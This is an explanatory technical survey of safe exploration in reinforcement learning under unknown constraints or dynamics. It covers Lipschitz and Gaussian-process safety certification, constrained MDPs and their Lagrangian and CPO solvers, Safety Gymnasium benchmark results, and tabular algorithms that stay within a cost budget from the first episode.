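# Safe exploration when the constraints are unknown in advance

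## What a learner must know before it can explore safely

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials could do irreversible damage. A walking robot improves by trying new steps, and some of those steps end in a fall that breaks a leg. Its designers can forbid the falls they anticipate, but they cannot anticipate them all, so the robot must discover some of the dangers itself without falling.

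Most research on the problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a textbook example, a cart has to balance a pole. The state consists of the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, and the actions push the cart left or right. The laws of physics determine the transitions, also called the "dynamics", and the reward is 1 at each time step while the pole stays up. A policy is a rule that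 picks an action in each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

An agent that knows the transitions and rewards can compute a good policy without acting. Reinforcement learning is for agents that don't know these and must act to find out. One common rule, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Another, R-max, assumes that every action the agent has not tried often enough earns the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. Under both rules, the agent discovers that an action is ruinous by taking it. In an Atari game, the agent loses some points this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) adds that cleverer exploration could be worse than random actions, since a bad plan that an agent follows coherently for a long time can do more harm than one bad move.

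The theory behind these rules mostly assumes that every mistake is recoverable. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that this assumption can take the form of a lower bound on rewards, a reset after each episode, or the ability to reach every state from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object to the last of these, called ergodicity, because most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. They contrast this with a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down, and for a long time stays low enough that it would still land safely if the engine were cut.

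"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) introduced safe exploration to the field of AI safety as one of a handful of research problems, and called it arguably the most studied of them. The paper argued that the possible failures become harder to list in advance as an agent's task becomes more complex. A programmer can give a robot helicopter a fixed manoeuvre for gaining height whenever it comes too near the ground, because few things can go wrong and she knows them all. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in so many ways that she is unlikely to list them all.

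Control engineers had worked on the same problem for much longer, starting from what they did know. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes what the older methods assume. Adaptive control adjusts a controller while it runs, but the engineer must already know the system's equations except for the values of some parameters. Robust control looks for a single controller that stays stable under every disturbance within a stated bound, and it works mainly for linear systems. Robust model predictive control re-plans a short sequence of commands at every step and also respects limits on the state, which it tightens by enough to absorb the worst disturbance. According to the paper, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem.

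### What exactly is unknown

A constraint function $g$ gives each state a safety value, with higher values being safer. A state is unsafe if its value is below the safety threshold $h$, and a violation is a visit to an unsafe state. The same definitions work for actions or for a controller's parameter settings. The constraint function, the dynamics, or both may be unknown to the learner, and the methods differ a good deal between these cases.

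*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies the case where the dynamics are known but the constraint function is not. In its example of a rover on unmapped terrain, the rover's model specifies that driving north leads to the next cell north, but not whether that cell is safe.

A learner may instead know the constraints but not the dynamics, like a driver on snow who can see the ditch but doesn't know how far the car will slide. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) addresses this case. The designers specify the admissible states in advance, and the learner has to model how the system moves. Whether the constraints or the dynamics are unknown matters when choosing a method. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025)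 compares earlier approaches, including one that handles unknown dynamics but needs a reset after each episode, and another that runs without resets but needs the dynamics in advance.

Sometimes the learner knows neither the transitions nor the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) handles such a problem by fitting a neural network for the constraint to 50,000 recorded expert transitions, so the learner doesn't have to gather that experience itself. In controller tuning, the engineer instead ignores what happens inside the system and treats the safety value as a single unknown function of the parameter setting.

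A known list of forbidden states is a common starting point. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes one standard formulation in which the designer supplies the set of unsafe states and a limit on the expected number of visits to them. If the learner also knows the dynamics, it can avoid these states by planning, without exploring. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics needs more than the list, because it must also avoid states that lead inevitably to a forbidden one. For example, a car two metres from a wall at motorway speed is not yet in a forbidden state, but it can't stop in time. In the experiments of *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the definition of an unsafe state is fixed, but the learner still has to work out which actions are viable, meaning that they leave some way of avoiding the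 unsafe states afterwards.

### Why safe data alone prove nothing about the next state

If safety values can jump arbitrarily between neighbouring states, a learner cannot infer from the states it has visited whether an unvisited state is safe. Suppose it has visited a thousand states and found them all safe. For any unvisited state $s$, one constraint function matches all thousand readings and lies above the threshold $h$ at $s$, while another matches them and lies below $h$ at $s$. The readings are equally probable under both functions, and more safe readings at other states would not change that. Turchetta and colleagues likewise call it impossible to keep every visited state safe with no prior knowledge of the safety feature, and give a discontinuous safety feature as an example.

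A probabilistic prior does not by itself let a learner find out about a state before visiting it. If the learner's beliefs about different states are independent, an observation at one state does not change its beliefs about the others. Independence is the usual assumption because it makes the computation easier. Moldovan and Abbeel dropped it because, to be safe, a learner must be able to learn about a state and action before it gets there.

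Liaw and Plaut use a starker version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem from earlier work by Plaut. One of its two actions has unbounded positive reward and the other has unbounded negative reward. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so it can only guess.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a general form of the result. Suppose the learner knows perfectly the safety values of a set of safe actions, but for every action outside the set, at least one constraint function fits that knowledge and makes the action unsafe. Then the learner can never leave the set, however long it experiments, because it already has all the data that safe behaviour could yield. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by $c$, the learner loses at least $cT$ over $T$ rounds.

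A learner can know that an unvisited state is dangerous only by extrapolating from its data, and the justification for extrapolating has to come from outside that data.

### The inputs a method needs

#### A safe place to start

Before the first trial the learner has no data, so someone must give it a starting point known to be safe. This may be a seed set of safe states or settings, or a backup policy, which is a cautious policy that can take over at any time. The starting point need not perform the task well. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) gives the example of a robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, where a setting that barely moves the arm is trivially safe.

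The safe actions a learner starts with must be informative. Sridharan and Yoo describe a learner that starts with the zero vector as its only safe action and faces an unknown linear constraint. The safety value of an action $a$ is $f^{\top}a$ for some unknown $f$. This value is zero at the zero vector whatever $f$ is, so the learner finds out nothing about the constraint however often it repeats that action.

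Showing that a starting policy is safe is harder when the dynamics are unknown, because the same policy leads to different states under different dynamics. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume a prior model, perhaps from a simulator, with a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy keeps its expected cost below the limit by some margin under every dynamics function the bound allows.

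#### A link from tried to untried

The simplest link is a limit on how fast safety can change. A function $g$ is Lipschitz continuous with Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two points,

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L \, d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. If the learner knows that the safety value at $x'$ is at least $l(x')$, then any $x$ with $l(x') - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$ is safe too, untried or not.

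For example, an engineer might tune one parameter of a drone's controller, using a stability margin as the safety value. The margin must stay above the threshold $h = 0.2$, and she is confident that it changes by at most $L = 2$ per unit of the parameter. At the seed setting of 1.00 she measures a margin of 0.8 with an instrument accurate to within 0.1, so the true margin is at least 0.7. Every setting within $(0.7 - 0.2)/2 = 0.25$ of the seed is therefore safe. She tries 1.25 and measures 0.6, so the true margin there is at least 0.5, and settings up to 1.40 are also safe. The second step is only 0.15 because the steps shrink as the margin approaches the threshold.

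All of this depends on $L$. If the margin fell by 4 per unit and the seed's true value were 0.8, the margin at setting 1.25 would be −0.2, and the engineer would have crashed the drone on a setting she had calculated to be safe. If she had chosen a more cautious $L = 6$, her first step would have been 0.08 instead of 0.25.

Even a correct $L$ is no use when every untried input is far from the known ones. Liaw and Plaut consider an agent that may either abstain, for a reward of zero, or commit to a policy that works well at the origin and has unknown effects elsewhere. The reward for committing might be 1 everywhere, or it might be $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, which is also 1 at the origin but falls as fast as the Lipschitz condition permits. If every input is at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is the number of rounds, the agent cannot tell the two apart without committing once, which under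 the second function loses $LT - 1$ relative to abstaining. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can then guarantee an average loss per round that shrinks to zero.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a more flexible link. It is a probability model over whole functions, and it gives each untried point a predicted value and a standard deviation. The user supplies a kernel $k(x, x')$, which states how strongly the values at two points are related. Given readings $\mathbf{y}$ at the tried points, with noise variance $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and a prior mean of zero, the prediction (the posterior) at $x$ is

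$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each tried point, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values among the tried points, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on where the learner measured but not on the readings.

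Back to the drone. Let the kernel be $k(x, x') = \exp(-(x - x')^2/2)$, which gives every setting a prior standard deviation of 1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1. The engineer now certifies a setting if its mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.2. After the single reading of 0.8 at 1.00, the mean at 1.25 is $0.969 \times 0.8/1.01$, or about 0.77. The rest follows in the same way (figures rounded at the end):

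| Setting | Mean and standard deviation after one reading | Lower bound | Mean and standard deviation after a second reading, 0.6 at 1.25 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.77, 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.62, 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 1.40 | 0.73, 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.52, 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 1.50 | 0.70, 0.48 | −0.26 | 0.44, 0.20 | 0.03 |

The second reading was worse than the first and lowered the predicted mean at 1.40. But the uncertainty there fell by more than the mean did, which made 1.40 safe to try. The engineer still has to avoid 1.50, even though its mean alone looks fine.

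The example uses two standard deviations, but a guarantee over all points and all rounds needs a multiplier that depends on the RKHS norm, a measure of how complex the function is relative to the kernel. The kernel is also as much of an assumption as $L$ was. If the true margin varies over distances of 0.05, the table is wrong even where its stated uncertainty is small. Turchetta and colleagues combine a GP, which bounds the safety value at each state, with a Lipschitz constant, which extends that bound to neighbouring states. GPs can also model unknown dynamics. Vignola and colleagues fit one to each coordinate of the next state, with the current state and action as the input.

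#### A measurement that worsens before disaster

To extrapolate safety to untried points, the learner needs a measurement that gets worse as trials approach the boundary. If every safe trial returns only "safe", the learner knows only that $g$ is at least $h$ at that point, and the Lipschitz rule certifies a radius of zero around it.

Measurements beyond the safety limit matter less. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) discusses problems in which a failed trial wrecks the experiment, so the experimenter finds out that it broke the limit but not by how much. A learner that stays safe doesn't need that number. Within the limit, even yes-or-no feedback can be enough if the chance of a "yes" varies with the safety value, because the learner can then estimate the value from how often repeated trials return "yes". Sridharan and Yoo's framework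 allows for this. When the constraint is known but the dynamics are not, observing the state is enough, because the learner can see how far it is from the forbidden region.

#### A way back

A state can meet the safety threshold and still leave the learner with no safe way back. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who avoids a slope because it leads into a valley with no lift. The learner therefore has to check returnability, which means that a safe path leads from the new state back to the certified safe set (everything it can currently show to be safe). Kim and colleagues pair this with reachability, the requirement that the learner can get to the state without passing through an unsafe one. Neither check is needed when an engineer tunes a controller and resets the system between trials, because the engineer can then try any setting after any other.

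### Where the main families get these inputs

Four families of methods dominate the subject. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost budget to the ordinary MDP. Gaussian-process safe optimisation starts from a seed and expands the set of points certified as safe. A shield uses a model and a formal safety rule to block or replace unsafe actions. Reachability methods compute the states of a continuous system from which some control policy can avoid the forbidden region.

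| Family | Safe start | Link to the untried | Warning measurement | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP | Usually none; a safe initial policy if training itself must be safe | Generalisation by the learned policy or model; an error bound where there is a guarantee | A cost at each step, which the learner incurs as it measures | Usually a reset after each episode |
| GP safe optimisation | Seed set | Kernel with a norm bound, often a Lipschitz constant as well | Noisy readings of the constraint function | A reset between trials, or a returnability check in an MDP |
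| Shielding | A starting state from which the shield can enforce the rule, or a backup policy | Model of the dynamics | None for the constraint, which the designers write down | Part of the shield's computation |
| Reachability | A starting state inside the computed safe set | Model of the dynamics with a bound on disturbances | None for the constraint; observed motion can refine the model | The control policy that keeps the system in the set |

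Shielding and reachability methods thus assume that the constraint is known and only the dynamics are unknown. GP safe optimisation does nearly the reverse. CMDP methods need the least prior knowledge, but in their common form they also give the weakest guarantees. Vignola and colleagues observe that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once they have converged, and may violate the constraint before then.

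## Stating the requirement as a constrained Markov decision process

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each state and action has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget $d$ for the expected total cost. If an episode lasts $T$ steps, the agent has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

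where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many episodes under the policy $\pi$. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference.

The cost can be anything a designer wants to limit. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) mentions the radiated power of a wireless transmitter and how often an autonomous car brakes. To express a safety threshold, a designer can set the cost to 1 in every state whose safety value $g(s)$ is below $h$, and 0 elsewhere. The expected total cost is then the expected number of violations per episode, and $d = 0.01$ allows one violation per 100 episodes on average. The designer doesn't have to know where the unsafe states are, but a sensor or, as a later section describes, a person has to register the cost when it occurs. The budget applies to the policy as a whole, so the policy may enter any unsafe state as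 long as it does so rarely enough.

### Solving a CMDP when everything is known

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes once per episode, with a budget of 0.5 for expected cost. The shortcut through a crowd has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the long way round has no reward or cost. A robot that always makes the same choice has to take the long way round to stay within budget, so it earns no reward. A robot that picks its route by tossing a fair coin has an expected cost of 0.5, which is within budget, and an expected reward of 0.5.

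An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. Bura and colleagues point out that a CMDP may not have one, and that it has no Bellman equation, the recursion that lets a planner work backwards from the last step and choose the best action in each state separately. In a CMDP, the best action in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy uses in all the others.

Planners get around this by choosing how often each action happens. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. Together these probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure. The expected reward and the expected cost are both linear in them, so the CMDP becomes a linear programme:

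$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\;& \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\;& \sum_a x_1(s,a) = \rho(s) \quad \text{for every } s, \\
& \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every } s' \text{ and } t < T, \\
& \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in $s$. The equalities make the probability of acting in a state equal to the probability of reaching it, and the last line is the budget. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every $x$ that satisfies the equalities comes from some policy. Dividing $x_t(s,a)$ by the total for that state, $\sum_{a'} x_t(s,a')$, recovers the policy. For the delivery robot, the programme maximises the probability of taking the short cut, subject to a limit of 0.5, and the solution is the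 coin toss.

The programme has one variable for every combination of step, state and action. One of Bura and colleagues' test problems has 21 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, so its programme has 420 variables and is easy to solve. A robot with continuous sensor readings has no finite list of states, so its programme would need infinitely many variables.

The Lagrangian form scales better. It replaces the budget with a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost:

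$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\Big(d - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. Both forms have the same optimal value, so the duality gap is zero. But the optimal $\lambda$ does not always identify the optimal policy. The robot's short cut has a net reward of $1 - \lambda$, so the robot always takes it when $\lambda$ is below 1 and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above 1. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, taking the short cut makes no difference to the total, and the fair coin is only one of many policies that are optimal for the inner problem.

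### Equal expected costs, unequal worst cases

Suppose the budget is $d = 1$. Policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and no cost in the others. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both are within budget. But if a cost of 1 is a scratched bumper and a cost of 1,000 is a wrecked car, most designers would not consider the two policies equally safe.

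Policy B is also hard to recognise. It has a probability of $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, of incurring no cost in the first 100 episodes, and a learner that relied on those episodes would then estimate its expected cost as zero.

A designer who cares about the difference can state the limit in another way. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) > b\Big] \le p.$$

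Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes (say the worst 1%). *TRC* (2023) takes this approach. A per-step limit caps the cost of each step separately, so an agent can't be careful for most of an episode and then use up the whole budget at once. The table assumes that each policy incurs its cost in a single step.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
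|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | Met | Met |
| Probability of any cost at most 1% | Broken | Met |
| Probability of a total above 10 at most 0.01% | Met | Broken |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes at most 10 | Met (1) | Broken (100) |
| Actual cost at most 1 at every step | Met | Broken |
| No cost, ever | Broken | Broken |

The two chance constraints permit different policies, so the choice of $b$ and $p$ matters as much as the decision to use a chance constraint. A chance constraint also doesn't depend on how far a bad episode's cost exceeds $b$. If policy B's rare accident had a cost of a million instead of a thousand, its entries in those two rows would stay the same.

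A limit at every step distinguishes the two policies only if it applies to the cost that actually occurs. Li and colleagues' stepwise limit applies instead to the expected cost at each step. If both policies incur their cost at step 50, both have an expected cost of 1 at that step, so either both meet the limit or both violate it.

If safe states cost 0 and unsafe states cost 1, a budget on expected cost also limits the probability of any violation. That probability can't exceed the expected number of violations, so a budget of 0.01 per episode keeps it to 1% or less. This guarantee fails when costs vary in size.

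Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget suits soft constraints such as battery use or wear, but is the wrong target where any cost means a catastrophe. They require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero. Since costs are never negative, this is equivalent to an expected-cost budget of $d = 0$, so existing CMDP solvers can at least be applied to it.

### Why the common solvers overspend first

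An agent that doesn't know the transitions, rewards and costs can't set up the linear programme. Common solvers instead start with a policy, usually a neural network, and improve it using the rewards and costs it collects.

Primal-dual methods, also called Lagrangian methods, alternate between two updates. They improve the policy for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, and then they correct the price:

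$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\},$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the average cost of recent episodes and $\eta$ is a step size. The price goes up when the agent overspends and down when it underspends.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 0.6$, and updates $\lambda$ after every episode. It takes the short cut and incurs a cost of 1, which is 0.5 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.3. The short cut is still worth 0.7, so the robot takes it again. After four such episodes, $\lambda$ is 1.2 and the robot goes the long way round. This lowers $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the robot takes the short cut in the next episode and alternates from then on. Its average cost approaches 0.5, although the policy it uses in every other episode has a cost of 1.

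The first four episodes are the problem for safe exploration. The Lagrange multiplier starts at zero because the robot has no evidence of danger, and it rises only after the robot has incurred the cost. A higher starting value would help, but choosing it well requires some idea of the costs in advance. Wagner and colleagues mention PID Lagrangian methods, which add terms to the multiplier update to damp the swings. They also mention RCPO, an earlier algorithm that converges to a policy within budget under certain assumptions, including that every local optimum is within budget. Neither result covers the policies the agent tries before converging.

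In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam and colleagues tried to keep the policy within budget at every update. Their method, CPO, predicts the cost of a candidate policy $\pi'$ from data collected under the current policy $\pi$:

$$\hat{J}_c(\pi') = J_c(\pi) + \sum_{s} x_{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_c(s,a).$$

Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the current policy's expected cost and $x_\pi(s)$ is how often it visits $s$ (for tasks without a fixed end, later visits count for less). The advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is how much more cost follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ than from following $\pi$ there. CPO then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among candidates that satisfy $\hat{J}_c(\pi') \le d$ and lie inside a trust region around $\pi$. The trust region limits the average KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities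 differ.

The prediction is inaccurate because it uses the states the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit different ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the predicted reward has the right value and slope at the current policy, so it is accurate for small changes and gets worse for larger ones. The same is true of the predicted cost. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that guarantees the constraint, but its steps would be too small in practice. CPO takes larger steps and has a bound on how far a single update can exceed the budget.

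That bound helps little at the start of training. A freshly initialised network may be far over budget, and if every policy in the trust region is over budget too, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the predicted cost most. It may need many such steps, and the agent incurs costs throughout. The advantages in the formula also come from costs that the agent has already incurred. The network may generalise from these to a dangerous state that the agent hasn't visited, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

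### From Safety Gym to Safety Gymnasium

In 2019, Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a benchmark for these algorithms made up of simulated environments that return a cost separately from the reward. They also supplied Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, which researchers still use for comparison. Ji and colleagues later extended the benchmark into Safety Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a robot with lidar (a laser range sensor) has to reach goals, push an object or circle an area without touching hazards. The velocity tasks set a speed limit for simulated walkers and swimmers. A typical cost budget is 25 per episode.

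Wagner and colleagues instead set the budget to zero for all the algorithms they compared, which exposes a weakness in each family. The average cost can't fall below a budget of zero, so a Lagrangian method's multiplier, which sets the penalty for cost, can never decrease. If the multiplier starts low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and once it is high, the agent stays too cautious permanently.

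CPO gets stuck in a different way. Wagner and colleagues construct a small problem in which the agent must enter a second state to earn its reward, and one of the two actions there incurs a cost. The best policy enters the state and takes the harmless action, earning the full reward at zero cost. CPO starts with a policy that mixes the actions in both states. This policy exceeds the cost limit, so CPO's updates reduce cost as quickly as possible. Entering the second state more often would raise the cost while the agent still sometimes takes the harmful action there, so no update makes it enter more often, even after it has stopped taking that action. If the agent entered half the time at the start, it can never earn more than half the available reward.

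At each update, SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm, computes the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region and requires only a fixed fraction of it, 75% in the main experiments. The rest of the step can go towards improving reward. At a fraction of 100%, the method is essentially CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that in a finite MDP the idealised update converges to the lowest achievable cost, and to the best reward available at that cost if the fraction is below 100%. For the practical version, which estimates gradients from samples, they prove only local improvement.

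They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps with five random initialisations. "Safety probability" is the share of episodes with no cost, and "safe reward" is the average reward when episodes with any cost count as zero. The table gives some of their results, with safe reward first and safety probability second.

| Algorithm | Car Circle | Point Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 0.99 | 1.6, 0.68 | 860, 1.00 |
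| CPO | 0.96, 0.99 | −1.3, 0.86 | 880, 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11, 0.81 | 0.09, 0.79 | 72, 0.60 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5, 0.86 | 1.3, 0.47 | 510, 0.58 |

SB-TRPO and CPO are about equal on Hopper Velocity, since SB-TRPO's safe reward varied by several hundred between runs. On Point Goal, CPO is safer than SB-TRPO but accomplishes nothing. SB-TRPO earns some reward there but still incurs a cost in 32% of episodes. Its average cost is 18, which would be well within a budget of 25. This is close to policy B from earlier, because most episodes incur no cost and the unsafe ones have an average cost of about 56 ($18/0.32$).

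Wagner and colleagues also gave the older algorithms a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, these became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were again clearly less safe. The researchers attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, and recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

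None of this is evidence about safe exploration, which Wagner and colleagues put outside their scope. They assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm. If an agent had to learn on a real robot, the costs that these algorithms incur during their 20 million steps would mean real harm.

### Staying within budget from the first episode

Some algorithms keep every policy they try within budget, with high probability. They are tabular, which means they keep separate counts for each state and action, so they only work on finite and fairly small problems. This guarantee is called "zero constraint violation", but it applies to each policy's expected cost, so the agent may still visit unsafe states.

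Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, present one called OptPess-LP. The learner must know a strictly safe policy $\pi_0$, whose expected cost $d_0$ is below $d$, and it must also know $d_0$ (though the authors show how to relax this). Call the difference $\Delta = d - d_0$ the slack. Costs and rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. After $n$ visits to a state and action at a given step of the episode, the learner's estimates there have an uncertainty of

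$$w = \sqrt{Z/n},$$

where $Z$ grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. The learner then does the following in each episode, with $S$ for the number of states:

1. It adds $(1 + TS)\,w$ to each estimated cost. One $w$ covers the error in the cost itself. The remaining $TSw$ covers errors in the transitions, since each of $S$ probabilities could be off by $w$ and ending up in the wrong state could add a cost of up to $T$.
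2. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward, which is larger for actions it has tried less often and for smaller slack.
3. If the inflated cost of $\pi_0$ is still at least halfway between $d_0$ and $d$, it runs $\pi_0$ again.
4. Otherwise it solves the linear programme with the inflated costs and rewards, and runs the solution.

The inflated cost is pessimistic, so a policy that satisfies the constraint under it also satisfies the true constraint with high probability. The inflated reward is optimistic, which leads the learner towards actions whose effects are uncertain. Without this reward bonus, the pessimism about cost would keep the learner near $\pi_0$ indefinitely.

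Regret is the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy within budget. For both of Liu and colleagues' algorithms, regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero as $K$ increases. Earlier algorithms had the same regret growth, but the total amount by which they exceeded the budget also grew like $\sqrt{K}$.

The second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for a learner that knows a policy with cost $d_0$ exists but doesn't have one. It tightens the cost limit by a margin that shrinks over time and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. Its total violation of the limit has a bound that doesn't depend on $K$. However, later episodes below the limit can offset earlier ones above it in this total, and the learner does exceed the limit early on.

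Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and called its performance "singularly bad" because it kept choosing the starting policy for very long stretches. This is unsurprising given the formulas. In their media-streaming problem, which has 21 states and 10 steps, a base station sends data to a device over a fast or a slow service. The fast service costs 1 each time, and the budget is 5. The starting policy has an expected cost of 1, and the learner may leave it once its inflated cost is below 3. The inflation can therefore add at most 2 over the ten steps, or 0.2 per step. The multiplier $1 + TS$ is 211, so $w$ has to fall below about 0.00095. For a run of a billion episodes at 99% confidence, $Z$ is about 37, so the learner has to use the starting policy for at least 41 million episodes.

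DOPE, Bura and colleagues' algorithm, needs the same starting knowledge but adds a second kind of optimism to the reward bonus by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. Because a favourable model could underestimate a policy's cost and endanger the budget, Bura and colleagues set the cost penalty large enough to cover the difference between the chosen model and any other plausible one, including the true one. The number of episodes the learner must spend on the starting policy then grows with the square of the number of states, compared with the cube in Liu and colleagues' bound.

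In tests on media streaming and on a problem with three states in a circle, averaged over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never went over budget, and DOPE's regret settled into $\sqrt{K}$ growth much sooner. OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm without the pessimism about cost, learned fastest on media streaming but went far over budget.

Li and colleagues extend the guarantee to problems with several objectives, such as speed and energy use, where the user supplies a preference between them. Their algorithm CSTRL learns a policy for a preference fixed in advance. Another explores once and can then compute a policy for any preference without further trials. Their results are purely theoretical. In the table, $A$ is the number of actions, and the bounds hold with high probability and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

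| Algorithm | Knowledge at the start | Spending while learning | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A policy with cost $d_0 < d$, and $d_0$ | Within budget in every episode | $\frac{T^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ in total |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | That a policy with cost $d_0$ exists | Over budget early; net total bounded | $\frac{T^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ in total |
| DOPE | A policy with cost $d_0 < d$, and $d_0$ | Within budget in every episode | $\frac{T^3}{\Delta}S\sqrt{AK}$ in total |
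| CSTRL (whole-episode budget) | A policy with cost $d_0 < d$, and $d_0$ | Within budget in every episode | $\frac{T^5}{\Delta^2}\sqrt{S^3A/K}$ for the final policy |

All four depend on counting visits to individual states, which is impractical for the robots in Safety Gymnasium, whose states have up to 88 dimensions. ActSafe and SOOPER, described in a later section, attempt to provide similar guarantees for continuous systems.

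### What slack buys

The slack $\Delta$ appears in the denominator of every bound, so a starting policy further below the budget means faster learning. CSTRL shows most directly why. At the start of an episode it tosses a weighted coin and runs either the known policy or the one it wants to try. If $\bar{c}$ is the highest cost the new policy could plausibly have, the learner picks the known policy with probability

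$$\psi = \frac{\bar{c} - d}{\bar{c} - d_0}$$

whenever $\bar{c}$ is above $d$. The expected cost of the mixture is then at most $(1-\psi)\,\bar{c} + \psi\, d_0 = d$.

In the media-streaming problem, a policy the learner knows nothing about has a cost of at most 10. With $d = 5$ and $d_0 = 1$, $\psi$ is 5/9, so in its first episode CSTRL would have a 4/9 chance of choosing its actions uniformly at random. If the starting policy had a cost of 4, that chance would fall to 1/6.

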